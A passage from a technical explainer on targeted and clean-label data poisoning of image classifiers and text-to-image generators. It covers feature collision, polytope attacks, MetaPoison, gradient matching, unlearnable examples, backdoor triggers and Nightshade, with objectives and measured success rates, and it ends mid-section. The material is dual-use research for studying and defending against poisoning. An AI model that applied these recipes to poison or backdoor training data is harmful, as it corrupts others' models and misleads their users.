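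Schwarzschild and colleagues reproduced this kind of attack with an even higher success rate, 92%. When they changed one condition at a time, the rate fell to 7% with the perturbation capped at 8 grey levels, to 4% with ResNet-18 in place of the small network, and to 7% with the target flipped left to right before the model saw it. One of their poisoned cat images was no longer recognisable as a cat. These results give little support to the idea that invisible changes are enough for feature collision to work on networks in which every layer trains.

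### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also transfers poorly between networks. Different networks compute different features from the same picture, so an altered image that matches the target's features in the surrogate model may not match them in the trainer's model. The poisoner can optimise against several surrogates at once, but each one adds hundreds or thousands of numbers that the image has to match. Zhu and colleagues found that the target then starts to become visible in the altered images. When they altered pictures of hooks to attack a picture of a fish, a fish's tail appeared in one and almost a whole fish in another.

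Their alternative, the convex polytope attack, surrounds the target with several poisoned images, none of which has to match it. With two poisoned images, the target should lie somewhere on the line between them in feature space. With three, it should lie in the triangle they form, and with more, in the many-cornered shape called a convex polytope. In each surrogate model, the poisoner minimises

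‖f(t) − (c₁f(x₁) + … + cₖf(xₖ))‖²

where x₁ to xₖ are the poisoned images and the weights c₁ to cₖ are zero or more and add up to 1. The software alternates between finding the best weights and adjusting the pixels.

If the distance reaches zero, the target's features are a weighted average of the poisoned images' features. A linear final layer then gives the target the same weighted average of their scores. If training puts every poisoned image on the "ship" side of the boundary, their scores are all positive, so the target's score is positive and it is classified as a ship too. This holds for any linear boundary that classifies the poisoned images as labelled. The target's position inside the shape can also vary from one network to another without changing the result.

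Zhu and colleagues tested this with five poisoned ship images in a training set of 500 small pictures, each time trying to get a different frog image classified as a ship. They optimised the poisoned images on 18 surrogate models and tested them on eight other networks, two with designs that no surrogate shared. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any network, while the convex polytope attack succeeded nearly half the time or more on most.

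This version almost never worked when training updated all the layers. The team then surrounded the target in the feature spaces of several layers at once, and the success rate passed 60% on networks that shared a design with a surrogate. The rate remained low on GoogLeNet, whose design differed most from the surrogates'.

### Putting the target in the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, pointed out a weakness. As soon as the target crosses into the shape, the distance is zero and the optimisation has nothing left to improve. The target therefore tends to end up just inside the edge, where a small difference between networks can push it out again. Their fix is to make all the weights equal, so that the poisoner minimises

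‖f(t) − (f(x₁) + … + f(xₖ)) / k‖²

The distance now reaches zero only when the target is at the average of the poisoned images. Each image can still miss the target, as long as the errors cancel out.

The change also makes the attack much faster, because the software no longer has to search for the weights. With the feature layers frozen, 4,000 rounds took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. In a version that also averages over several randomly thinned copies of each surrogate, success rates rose by about 7 percentage points with frozen layers and by nearly 27 when all the layers trained. To check that centring was responsible, the team tried nine sets of fixed but unequal weights and found that the attack generally worked better when the weights were more even.

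Most of these tests allowed changes of up to 25 grey levels, which people can probably see. Aghakhani and colleagues varied this limit in a shorter run with five poisoned images, and the attack succeeded 42.5% of the time at 25 levels, 33% at about 8 and 4.5% at about 2.5. The changes it needs are far less visible than those needed for blending, but it falls well short of the 2-level result on dogs and fish.

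An attacker also rarely knows which photograph the model will see. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore replaced the target's features with the average over several photographs of the same object. For pictures of cars on a turntable, using five angles instead of one raised the attack's success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to just under 50%, with the same number of poisoned images.

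The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues compares the three methods with a budget of 8 and frozen feature layers. In each case, the poisoner optimises the images on one network, and the trainer then uses either that network or a different one. TinyImageNet has more classes than CIFAR-10 and slightly larger images.

| Method | CIFAR-10, same network | CIFAR-10, different network | TinyImageNet, same network | TinyImageNet, different network |
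|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest when the poisoner knows the trainer's network, but all three methods mostly fail when the network is different. The better transfer that Zhu, Aghakhani and their colleagues report therefore depends heavily on optimising on many surrogates. The surrogates' training data also matters. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, the success rates of both polytope methods fell to between 20% and 25% when that data shared no images with the data used to train the trainer's network.

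Even with several surrogates, feature collision can work better than surrounding the target. Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned images in the training set of 2,500. On networks the poisoner had not seen, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time, and the convex polytope attack, which surrounds the target, succeeded 37% of the time. With 50 poisoned images, the two attacks succeeded about equally often.

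More recent results show the same ranking of the methods when the poisoner knows the network. With 500 poisoned images among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, *SAGE* reports success rates of 15% to 35% for feature collision, depending on the budget, and 95% to 100% for Bullseye Polytope.

Averages like these hide large differences between targets. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained clean models 100 times and recorded the models' confidence in the right label for each test picture throughout training. Feature collision succeeded 1.2% of the time on the pictures with the highest confidence and 28.4% of the time on those with the lowest. For Bullseye Polytope, the rates were 49.8% and 94.7%. The clean models classified even the lowest-confidence pictures correctly by the end of training. A poisoner who can choose among several targets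 would therefore succeed much more often than one who needs a particular picture misclassified.

The polytope methods, like feature collision, target the feature space of an existing network. A trainer who starts from random parameters has no such space yet, so Geiping and colleagues developed gradient matching for that case.

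## Can it work on an unknown model trained from scratch?

To poison a network that starts from random parameters, the poisoner has to predict how the altered pixels will influence the training run itself.

### One optimisation problem inside another

Suppose the training set holds N images, x₁ to x_N, with labels y₁ to y_N, and Δᵢ is the perturbation added to image xᵢ. For every image the poisoner doesn't control, Δᵢ is zero. The trainer looks for the parameters that best fit the altered set:

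θ(Δ) = the θ that minimises (1/N) Σ L(F(xᵢ + Δᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

Here F(x, θ) is the network's output for the image x. The poisoner looks for the perturbations, within the budget, that minimise

L(F(t, θ(Δ)), y′)

where t is the target and y′ is the wrong label that the poisoner wants it to receive. This is the poisoner's loss, which is small when the trained model gives the target that label. Mathematicians call the combination a bilevel problem, because the poisoner can't evaluate a choice of pixels without first solving the trainer's problem.

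A pixel affects the poisoner's loss only through the model's final parameters, which depend on every step of training. To find out how the loss would change if one pixel became slightly brighter, the poisoner would have to apply the chain rule backwards through the whole run. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) puts the length of such a run at about 100,000 steps in its own experiments. For a network with 11 million parameters, storing the parameters after every step would take about 4.4 terabytes, and the poisoner would have to repeat the run after each small change to the pixels.

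Even an exact answer would be of limited use because it would fit only one run, and the trainer's run will have different random starting values and a different order of images. Numerical errors also grow with every step. Earlier researchers had poisoned simple models by differentiating through all of training, but the approach failed on deep networks.

### Looking two steps ahead

MetaPoison replaces the full run with two training steps. Starting from a partly trained network with parameters θ₀, the software computes

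θ₁ = θ₀ − α ∇L(θ₀, Δ)

θ₂ = θ₁ − α ∇L(θ₁, Δ)

and then changes the perturbations in the direction that lowers the poisoner's loss at θ₂. The chain rule now has to pass through only two steps, which researchers call unrolling. Huang and colleagues justify the short horizon with an earlier proof that, under mild conditions, the error from stopping after a few steps shrinks exponentially as the number of steps grows.

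Perturbations computed on a single network worked on that network at that point in its training, but not on newly started ones. The method therefore uses 24 networks at different stages of training, measured in epochs, or passes through the training set. In each of 60 rounds, it averages the poisoner's loss over all 24, adjusts the pixels once, and trains every network for one more epoch on clean images. A network that reaches the final stage starts again from new random values. The perturbations must therefore work at any stage of training and from many starting points.

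The team tested this on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8 grey levels plus a slight shift in colours. For each setting, they trained 60 new models, six for each of ten targets. When they poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images, between 40% and 90% of attacks succeeded, depending on the network and the classes involved. Feature collision never succeeded under the same conditions. Accuracy on other pictures barely changed. The poisoned images also worked on networks of other designs, though how well depended on the network used to make them. Images made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other designs, while images made on one of those, VGG13, did much worse on ResNet20.

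The poisoner optimises the outcome directly, so they can also choose other goals. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that the model would stop recognising one particular bird. All 20 models they trained misclassified it. A person could do the same to a face-recognition system by submitting altered photographs of themselves, though Huang and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set in their test.

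Google Cloud AutoML, which trained a classifier on uploaded pictures without revealing the network or the training settings, provided a more realistic test. The team uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images perturbed using ResNet20 and trained 20 models. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, a little over 15% of the models classified the target bird as a dog. With so few models, that rate is based on only a few successes.

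The method requires a lot of computation. Geiping and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MetaPoison, put the total at 8,893 training epochs. Most of these come from 60 rounds on 24 networks, with each round taking about six epochs per network. This is still manageable for CIFAR-10 and a small network, where 500 images take about six hours of graphics-card time. For ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues estimated more than 500 days.

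### Matching gradients

Training on the target image with the wrong label would lower the poisoner's loss, but clean-label poisoning doesn't allow mislabelled images. Gradient matching instead alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient resembles the one that the mislabelled target would have produced.

Let gₜ be the gradient for the target with the wrong label, and let gₚ be the sum of the gradients for the poisoned images with their correct labels. Both describe how the loss changes with the network's parameters. The poisoner minimises

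1 − (gₜ · gₚ) / (‖gₜ‖ ‖gₚ‖)

The fraction is the cosine similarity between the two gradients, so the objective reaches zero when they point in exactly the same direction.

The poisoned images' gradients have to match gₜ only when added together. For example, in a network with two parameters, suppose gₜ is (3, 4) and two poisoned images have the gradients (4, 1) and (−1, 3). Their cosine similarities with gₜ are about 0.78 and 0.57, but their sum is (3, 4), which equals gₜ.

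The objective leaves out the gradients' length because that length varies enormously during training, so a length matched at one moment would be wrong at the next. When Geiping and colleagues replaced the cosine with the squared distance between the gradients, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 61%. The squared distance worked better only in very narrow networks.

The poisoner starts with a clean, trained network and picks images from the class that the target should be mistaken for. To have an otter classified as a Labrador retriever, for example, the poisoner alters pictures of Labradors. The software adds a random perturbation within the allowed limit to each image, then optimises the perturbations over 250 rounds.

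Every round begins with data augmentation. The poisoner's software shifts, crops and flips the images at random, as trainers commonly do to make their data more varied. Each pixel of a shifted picture is a weighted average of nearby pixels in the original, so the augmentation is differentiable, meaning the software can trace the effect of a change back to the original pixels. The software then computes the cosine objective and how it would change with each pixel, which requires taking the gradient of a gradient. It adjusts the pixel values by a small step and clips any change that exceeds the budget, which researchers call projection.

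The optimization easily gets stuck, so the software repeats the whole procedure from eight random starting perturbations and keeps the set with the lowest objective value. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the calculation doesn't use clean images, so the method needs much less computation than MetaPoison.

On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images poisoned and a budget of 16, the attack always succeeded when the trainer didn't augment the data, but only 32.5% of the time when the trainer did. The success rate rose to 91% when the poisoner included augmentation in the optimisation.

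### When ordinary training lowers the poisoner's loss

Geiping and colleagues adapt a classical theorem to explain why this can work. In their version, a training step always lowers the poisoner's loss if it meets two conditions. First, the trainer's gradient, computed from clean and poisoned images together, must point less than 90 degrees away from the poisoner's gradient. Second, the step must be short enough, because a gradient gives only the slope at the current position, and a long step could overshoot to where the loss rises again. The safe length shrinks as the angle approaches 90 degrees, or as the trainer's gradient grows relative to the poisoner's.

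If the angle stays clearly below 90 degrees after some point in training, and the steps stay short enough, the poisoner's gradient shrinks towards zero. This means training approaches a point where the poisoner's loss is flat, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loss is low there.

The attack's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The poisoner aligns them only for the surrogate's parameters, but the trainer's network passes through many other sets of parameters. Geiping and colleagues have no proof that the alignment carries over, so they measured it in a ResNet-18. The gradients stayed aligned on average until the end of the poisoned training run, whereas in a clean run they came to oppose each other after the first phase.

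### Success on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, Geiping and colleagues drew ten random combinations of target and classes and trained eight new networks for each. They poisoned 500 images with a budget of 16. On ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time and MetaPoison 42.5%. When the team put the older objectives into the same procedure, Bullseye Polytope reached 3.75% and feature collision 1.25%. On a shallow six-layer network with a budget of 32, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 79% of the time and gradient matching 86%.

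ImageNet has more than a million training images in 1,000 classes. The attack used publicly available trained networks as surrogates, and computing the perturbations took less than four hours on a graphics card. Altering 0.1% of the images by at most 8 grey levels out of 255 compromised a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. On the smaller ResNet-18, altering 0.05% of the images within the same limit was enough for an 80% success rate. These results are rough because the tests used about ten targets and trained only one network for each.

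The share of poisoned images is also misleadingly small, because all of them come from one class. In a set with 1,000 equal classes, each class makes up only 0.1% of the images, as Huang and colleagues point out. To get an otter classified as a Labrador, a poisoner would therefore have to alter nearly every training picture of a Labrador, or about half of them in the ResNet-18 test. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the images is a tenth of a class.

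One person posting pictures online would rarely control that much. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 of them, depending on the class.

The attack can still work when the trainer discards many of the images. In tests on ImageNet, it succeeded in all five runs when the trainer randomly discarded half of all images, clean and poisoned, and in three when the trainer discarded 70%. The poisoner doesn't need the trainer's exact data either. When the surrogate had also trained on only a random half of the images, the attack succeeded in four runs out of five.

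Aiming at several targets at once is harder because the same poisoned images have to match a different gradient for each target. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the success rate per target fell from 90% for one target to 65% for two and 36% for four.

### Networks the poisoner did not expect

In most of these tests, the poisoner knew the network's design. The benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues includes designs the poisoner didn't prepare for and sets stricter conditions. The poisoner uses ResNet-18 as the surrogate and alters 500 CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 grey levels, while the trainer uses ordinary augmentation. The first four rows below show success rates over 100 random targets. The last row comes from a run by Geiping and colleagues under the benchmark's rules.

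| Method | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 0% | 1% | 3% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3% | 3% | 1% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | 45% | 25% | 8% | 26% |
| Gradient matching, six surrogates | 49% | 38% | 35% | 41% |

Of these methods, only gradient matching poses much of a threat here. But its success rate on ResNet-18 is half what it was at a budget of 16, and it usually fails on VGG11. Using six surrogates largely solves that problem, but the six included two networks of each design in the table. The result shows that one set of poisoned images can work on several designs the poisoner anticipated, and is weaker evidence that it would work on an unanticipated one.

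On TinyImageNet, with 250 poisoned images and a known network design, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient matching 32%. Each figure comes from only 25 trials, too few to tell which method is better.

Geiping and colleagues also tested their attack on Google's AutoML service, using a poisoned version of ImageNet and a single target. In all five training runs, the poisoner's label was among the model's top five guesses, but it was the top guess only once. The budget was 32, four times that of the benchmark, so this is poor evidence that changes people can't see would work.

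Schwarzschild and colleagues also showed why earlier reports made poisoning look easier. When they added normalisation, augmentation and the optimiser most often used to train image networks to the older attacks' original set-ups, the success rate of feature collision fell from 92% to 51%, and that of convex polytope from 88% to below 20%. A clean-label backdoor attack's rate fell from 86% to 1%. Moving the convex polytope attack to a different network cut its rate to 16%, and flipping the target image left to right cut it to 40%.

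The team did not repeat these separate tests for gradient matching. That attack's 26% average was measured with augmentation and the common optimiser, but the team never flipped the target image, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the attack would work on a different photograph of the same object.

### Easy and hard targets

Like feature collision and Bullseye Polytope, gradient matching works much better on some targets than on others. Xu and colleagues took the first 100 airplane pictures in CIFAR-10's test set and used gradient matching to push each one towards each of the nine other classes. They tested each of these 900 attacks on eight newly trained networks. The poisoner could alter 1% of the training images and knew the clean data, the network's design and the training procedure.

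On average, the attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time. Of these attacks, 58.67% worked on all eight networks, while 17.44% worked on at most three (a success rate below 40%).

To predict which targets are hard without running an attack, Xu and colleagues look at how consistently clean models classify them during training. They train M clean networks for N epochs each and check after every epoch whether the network gives the target its correct label. The score, called ergodic prediction accuracy or EPA, is the share of correct answers:

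EPA = correct answers / (M × N)

With 100 networks and 40 epochs, each CIFAR-10 picture is checked 4,000 times. A score near 1 means almost every network recognised the picture early and kept recognising it, so a few poisoned images are unlikely to change its classification. A low score means the picture lies close to a boundary between classes, or on the wrong side of one.

Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, 90% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.6775, and 99% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.0275. The 99% figure overstates the poisoner's power, because even clean networks almost never recognised that car. For airplanes, attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the 50 pictures with the highest EPA and 94% of the time on the 50 with the lowest.

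A trained model's final confidence is no substitute for EPA. In a test that aimed to make models misclassify airplanes as birds, clean models ended training more than 99.8% confident on average about each of two groups of airplanes, which differed only during training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the group with the higher EPA and about 90% of the time on the other.

EPA takes no account of which wrong label the poisoner wants, so the team added a measure called poisoning distance. Starting from a clean model with parameters θ, it is the smallest η for which a model with the parameters

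θ − η gₜ

gives the target the wrong label. In other words, it is the shortest single step along the poisoner's gradient that produces the intended mistake. The computation takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels. For deer, the average distance was 0.123 for the label that was hardest to induce and 0.092 for the easiest, as expected. For horses, the order was reversed.

Adding more poison doesn't fully make up for a hard target. For the ten CIFAR-10 pictures with the highest EPA, raising the poisoned share of the training set from 1% to 5% increased the attack's success rate only from 64% to 72.5%. For the ten with the lowest EPA, the attack succeeded 70% of the time even with a poisoned share of 0.1%.

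These measures work best at the extremes. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, the correlation between EPA and the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so the score accounted for about 2% of the variation. On TinyImageNet, EPA failed. For one wrong label, attacks succeeded 66% of the time on the pictures with the highest scores and 25% on those with the lowest, the opposite of the expected pattern. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class were too few for the clean networks to train well. A trainer could use EPA to find vulnerable pictures in a set like CIFAR-10, but there is little reason yet to trust it on large scraped datasets.

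### Networks that output perturbations

MetaPoison and gradient matching optimise each set of images separately, so a poisoner with new images has to start again. The alternative is to train a second network, called a generator, to take an image and output a perturbation for it. Training adjusts the generator's parameters instead of the pixels. The trained generator can then produce a perturbation for a new image in one pass.

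This saves work only if the generator also works on images it wasn't trained on. *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator* (2024) trained one on part of a dataset and found that its perturbations worked well on the rest. However, in *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator*, Li, Cai and colleagues warn that most methods with the same aim produce perturbations so closely tied to one training set that they lose much of their effect on other data.

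Images can be made "unlearnable", so that a model trained on them learns the perturbations instead of the content and fails on ordinary pictures. This usually requires control of nearly the whole training set. Two earlier methods fail when as little as 10% of the data is clean, according to *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*. The approach therefore suits someone who releases a complete dataset better than someone who posts a few pictures on the web.

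BAIT is a recent method for cases where the trainer starts from an existing model instead of random parameters. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Priors Backfire* that such models resist earlier perturbations, because they already recognise what is in the picture and rely less on shortcuts. Like MetaPoison, BAIT looks a few training steps ahead. In the inner problem, a surrogate trains on perturbed images with their correct labels. In the outer problem, a generator adds a perturbation made for one class, such as cars, to a picture from another class, such as dogs, and adjusts the perturbation until the surrogate classifies the picture as a car. The generator thereby learns to make perturbations that outweigh the picture's content. The changes stay within 8 grey levels.

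The team then retrained all the layers of a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet. The model reached 84% accuracy on ordinary test images when retrained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was between 23% and 83% with images altered by six earlier methods, and 14% with BAIT's images, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, BAIT reduced accuracy from 56% to 21%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing.

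The same technique can plant a backdoor trigger. The poisoner replaces the single target with many pictures that carry the trigger, then optimises the poisoned images so that the trained model gives all the pictures with the trigger the chosen label. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two such methods: Sleeper Agent, which optimises with gradients, and COMBAT, which trains a trigger generator. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives its trigger from a formula and needs no training.

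## How is a text-to-image model made to confuse two concepts?

A text-to-image generator learns how the words of a prompt should guide the removal of noise. It has no fixed labels or boundaries between them, so a poisoner who wants cats in place of dogs has to change the result of every prompt that mentions dogs, whatever the pose or setting. Shan and colleagues built *Nightshade* on the observation that a poisoner who attacks one word competes only with the pictures that teach that word. Competing with the whole training set would look hopeless, since large generators train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures or more, and gradient matching needed about half the Labrador pictures in ImageNet to change the label of a single otter.

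### How many pictures teach one word

The team counted how often each concept occurs in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, the part of LAION-5B that a scoring model rated as attractive. More than 92% of the concepts each appear in under 0.04% of the captions, which the team calls concept sparsity. This count misses some relevant pictures, since a picture captioned "puppy" also shows the model what dogs look like. When the team included captions with related meanings, the shares rose, but most concepts were still rare.

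A concept that appears in 0.04% of a billion training pairs has 400,000 pictures, far more than one person could match, but in a million pairs it has only 400. If a developer updates a finished model with 100,000 new pairs, only about 40 would show that concept. Two hundred poisoned images would then outnumber the clean ones five to one while making up just 0.2% of the new data. Sparsity therefore helps a poisoner most when the trainer is updating a model and the concept is rare, so a common word like "dog" is a harder target than most.

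### Mislabelled pictures as a baseline

Shan and colleagues needed between 500 and 1,000 dirty-label pairs, such as cat photographs with dog captions, to change what a generator drew for one concept. That is few enough to support the argument from sparsity, but the method is inefficient. A caption such as "a dog asleep on a sofa by the window" also changes what the model learns about sofas and windows. Ordinary cat pictures also differ in breed, pose and background, so they change what the model learns about "dog" in inconsistent ways.

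### Captions, anchors and perturbations

In *Nightshade*, the poisoner starts with a large collection of captioned pictures and computes the cosine similarity between each caption's text features and those of the word "dog". The software then draws at random from the 5,000 closest captions, so a trainer who repeats the calculation can't tell which ones the poisoner used. These captions describe little besides dogs, which concentrates the effect on that word. The poisoner will alter the photograph that originally came with each chosen caption.

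The poisoner then needs pictures of the destination concept, the one the model should draw instead. To get pictures of cats, the poisoner has an existing generator produce one image for each picture to be altered, using the prompt "a photo of a cat". Shan and colleagues call these anchor images. With such a short prompt, a generator tends to produce a typical cat in the middle of the frame, so the anchors resemble one another much more than cat photographs from the web do. The poisoner never posts the anchors and uses them only as targets for the optimisation.

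Finally, the software pairs each dog photograph x with an anchor xᵃ and looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

‖F(x + δ) − F(xᵃ)‖² + α · max(LPIPS(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

F computes the features in the surrogate generator, p is the perturbation budget of 0.07, and α sets the weight of the penalty for exceeding it. A perturbation with an LPIPS distance of 0.05 adds no penalty, while one with a distance of 0.09 adds 0.02α. *Nightshade* can therefore use the whole budget without penalty, whereas the feature-collision objective penalises every pixel change, however small, and so always sacrifices some closeness to the target.

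Recaptioning the altered image doesn't stop it from poisoning the model. Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* that the shift in the generator's features doesn't carry over to captioning models.

### Why consistent pictures can outweigh varied ones

Shan and colleagues reason that clean pictures of a concept vary so much that their effects on training partly cancel out, while poisoned pictures all change the model in the same direction. As a simplified example, suppose a generator already draws dogs well, and a trainer updates it with 400 clean dog pictures and 50 poisoned ones. Because the model has already learned what dogs generally look like, each clean picture's gradient mostly reflects its own details, such as a collar or a lawn. If every gradient has length 1 and the clean ones point in unrelated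 directions, their sum has a length of about √400, or 20. If the poisoned ones all point the same way, their sum has a length of 50. The update then moves "dog" towards cats, even though clean pictures outnumber poisoned ones eight to one.

This advantage shrinks as training goes on. Once the model starts to draw dogs as cats, the clean pictures' gradients also begin to align, pushing it back towards dogs, and the outcome depends on where the two sets of gradients balance. The argument is also weaker for a model that starts from random parameters, because the clean pictures share many features that the model still has to learn.

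### Tests on four generators

The team tested the attack on 121 concepts (91 everyday objects and 30 art styles). They trained a small latent diffusion model from scratch on 1 million pairs. They also took three pretrained models, Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, and trained them further on 100,000 clean pairs plus the poison.

A CLIP classifier was used to evaluate the images that the poisoned models produced. With 50 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time, and with 200 it succeeded more than 84% of the time. The baseline attack needed 500 to 1,000 mislabelled pairs. Images that CLIP still classified as the right concept were often malformed, such as a dog with six legs. When 185 people rated how well the images matched their prompts, their ratings also showed that the attack worked.

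Some images would fail the CLIP test even without poison. Wu and colleagues used the same kind of measure with a list of 100 concepts, and a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9%. Most of the effect must therefore come from the poison. But a count of failed images can't support Shan and colleagues' claim that fewer than 100 images are enough for complete control over what SDXL draws for a prompt.

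The tests also did not cover a full-sized model trained from scratch on poisoned data, since a million pairs is a tiny training set by the standards of commercial generators. The larger models had already learned their concepts from clean data, but the update that followed held few clean pictures of each. Poisoning would be much harder if a developer mixed the same 200 images into billions of others, because the number of poisoned images needed grows with the amount of clean data. Other attacks on text-to-image models also mainly target fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, according to *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons a different part of the process.

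### What changes inside the model

The denoising network contains cross-attention layers, which link each word of the prompt to regions of the picture. For any generated image, researchers can average these links into a map of the regions the model associates with a given word. Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) used such maps in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* to look for the effect of poisoning. Several of them had also worked on *Nightshade*.

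Researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 20,000 image-text pairs, 200 of which were poisoned, and prompted the resulting models with "a photo of bird". A model whose poison linked "fish" to bicycles still drew a bird, and the map for the word "bird" showed the bird's outline. When the poison linked "bird" to chandeliers, the model drew a chandelier, and the map showed the chandelier's outline. The word still controlled the main object but produced the wrong one. These are individual examples, but they are consistent with the idea that a small amount of poison can change what one word produces without affecting other words.

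### Transfer to other generators

To measure transfer, Shan and colleagues computed poison on each of their models and tested it on all of them. Success rates ranged from 72% to 96%, depending on the combination.

Wu and colleagues, who include four of the people behind *Nightshade*, however, later wrote that clean-label poison computed for one generator is likely to have little effect on others, because the poisoner needs to know the feature space of the model under attack. They gave no measurements to support this, whereas *Nightshade* measured transfer directly. The disagreement is partly about how different the other generator is. As Ding and colleagues explain, Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 share an encoder, and SDXL has a retrained encoder of the same design. Poison should therefore transfer well within this family.

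The attack also worked on DeepFloyd, which generates pixels directly and has no such encoder. This suggests the perturbations can carry visual features of the destination concept that several kinds of network respond to. But one model from 2023 is a narrow basis for predictions about current generators, whose developers have trained new encoders on different data.

### Spread to related words

Poison aimed at "dog" also damages images of related things, such as "puppy" and "wolf". *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this effect to the structure that such words share in the model's internal representation. The text encoder places words with similar meanings close together, so training that changes how the denoising network responds to one word tends to change how it responds to nearby words too.

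Shan and colleagues measured how the damage from poisoning one concept spread to others, based on the distance between their text features. The closest concepts were damaged nearly as much as the poisoned one, and the damage faded with distance until concepts far away were mostly unharmed. The damage also reached concepts that weren't synonyms. For example, poison aimed at "fantasy art" harmed images of dragons and imitations of the fantasy illustrator Michael Whelan, though neither prompt contained that phrase.

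*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025), by a separate group, describes a different attack that poisons generators so that harmless prompts, such as "a photo of a cat", produce unsafe images. Here too, the effect spread to prompts that the attacker hadn't chosen, and the similarity between concepts was an important factor. The spread is a drawback for that attacker because more users will notice that something is wrong, but it is useful for an illustrator because someone who wants to imitate fantasy art can't avoid the damage just by rewording the prompt.

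### Poisoning hundreds of concepts at once

When Shan and colleagues poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL, the model got worse even on prompts that contained no poisoned concept. They describe this as disabling the model's ability to generate images for any prompt. Ding and colleagues call it model implosion and studied it in more detail.

The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL on sets of 50,000 image-caption pairs. Each poisoned concept, drawn from a list of 500 frequent nouns, had 40 poisoned images linked to a randomly chosen destination concept. The researchers then generated five images for each of 1,000 nouns, half of them from a second list that they never poisoned. They counted an image as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded a threshold that about 90% of images from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5 pass.

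| Concepts poisoned | Share of training pairs poisoned | SD 1.5, clean-label: unpoisoned concepts | SD 1.5, clean-label: poisoned concepts | SDXL, dirty-label: unpoisoned concepts | SDXL, dirty-label: poisoned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | – | 88.2% | – |
| 100 | 8% | 71.7% | 81% | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 250 | 20% | 62.5% | 60.4% | 52% | 51.6% |
| 500 | 40% | 54.8% | 58.4% | 47.4% | 47.2% |

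The attack damages the model, but it takes a lot of poisoned data. With 250 concepts, a fifth of all the training pairs are poisoned, a share that no individual posting pictures online could reach in a scraped dataset. Even then, about half of SDXL's images still passed the test, so "disabling" the model overstates the result. Stable Diffusion 2.1 came closer to being disabled. With 250 concepts poisoned, 81% of its images matched their prompts, but only 17% also passed a threshold for visual quality, and many were a single block of colour.

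The poisoned concepts also did no worse than the unpoisoned ones, and in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 100 concepts poisoned, they did better. Forty clean-label images per concept apparently weren't enough to replace one concept with another, and the model's overall quality fell instead. The attention maps support this reading. As the number of poisoned concepts grew, the maps for unpoisoned words such as "seashell" and "balloon" turned into scattered noise. In a prompt with two objects, the maps for both became nearly the same, so the model no longer distinguished the objects.

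Clean-label poison did less harm than dirty-label poison. With 250 concepts poisoned, 62% of all images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were accurate after clean-label poisoning, compared with 43.3% after dirty-label poisoning. The dirty-label images were generated pictures of the destination concept, made with prompts like those for *Nightshade*'s anchors. Hiding the poison in a perturbation therefore weakens it somewhat. Much of *Nightshade*'s advantage over the original baseline probably comes from its typical pictures and focused captions.

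A smaller experiment shows more clearly what happens when a concept has no clean pictures. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned another generator on 5,000 pictures from 100 ImageNet classes and mislabelled all 50 pictures in each poisoned class. With ten classes poisoned, the generator drew the right thing only 1.3% of the time for those classes, but its accuracy on the rest barely changed, falling from 73.5% to 72.4%. Poisoning all 100 also damaged the classes that weren't poisoned, and accuracy on the other 900 fell to 19%.

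The harm to other concepts also depends on the variety of concepts in the training data. On CIFAR-10, where the only captions are ten class names, a generator still drew unpoisoned classes correctly 87.4% of the time with eight of the ten classes poisoned. Word frequency made little difference in LAION-Aesthetic, where poisoning the nouns ranked from about 1,500 to 2,000 by frequency did roughly as much harm to other concepts as poisoning the top 500.

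### Why many wrong links damage the rest

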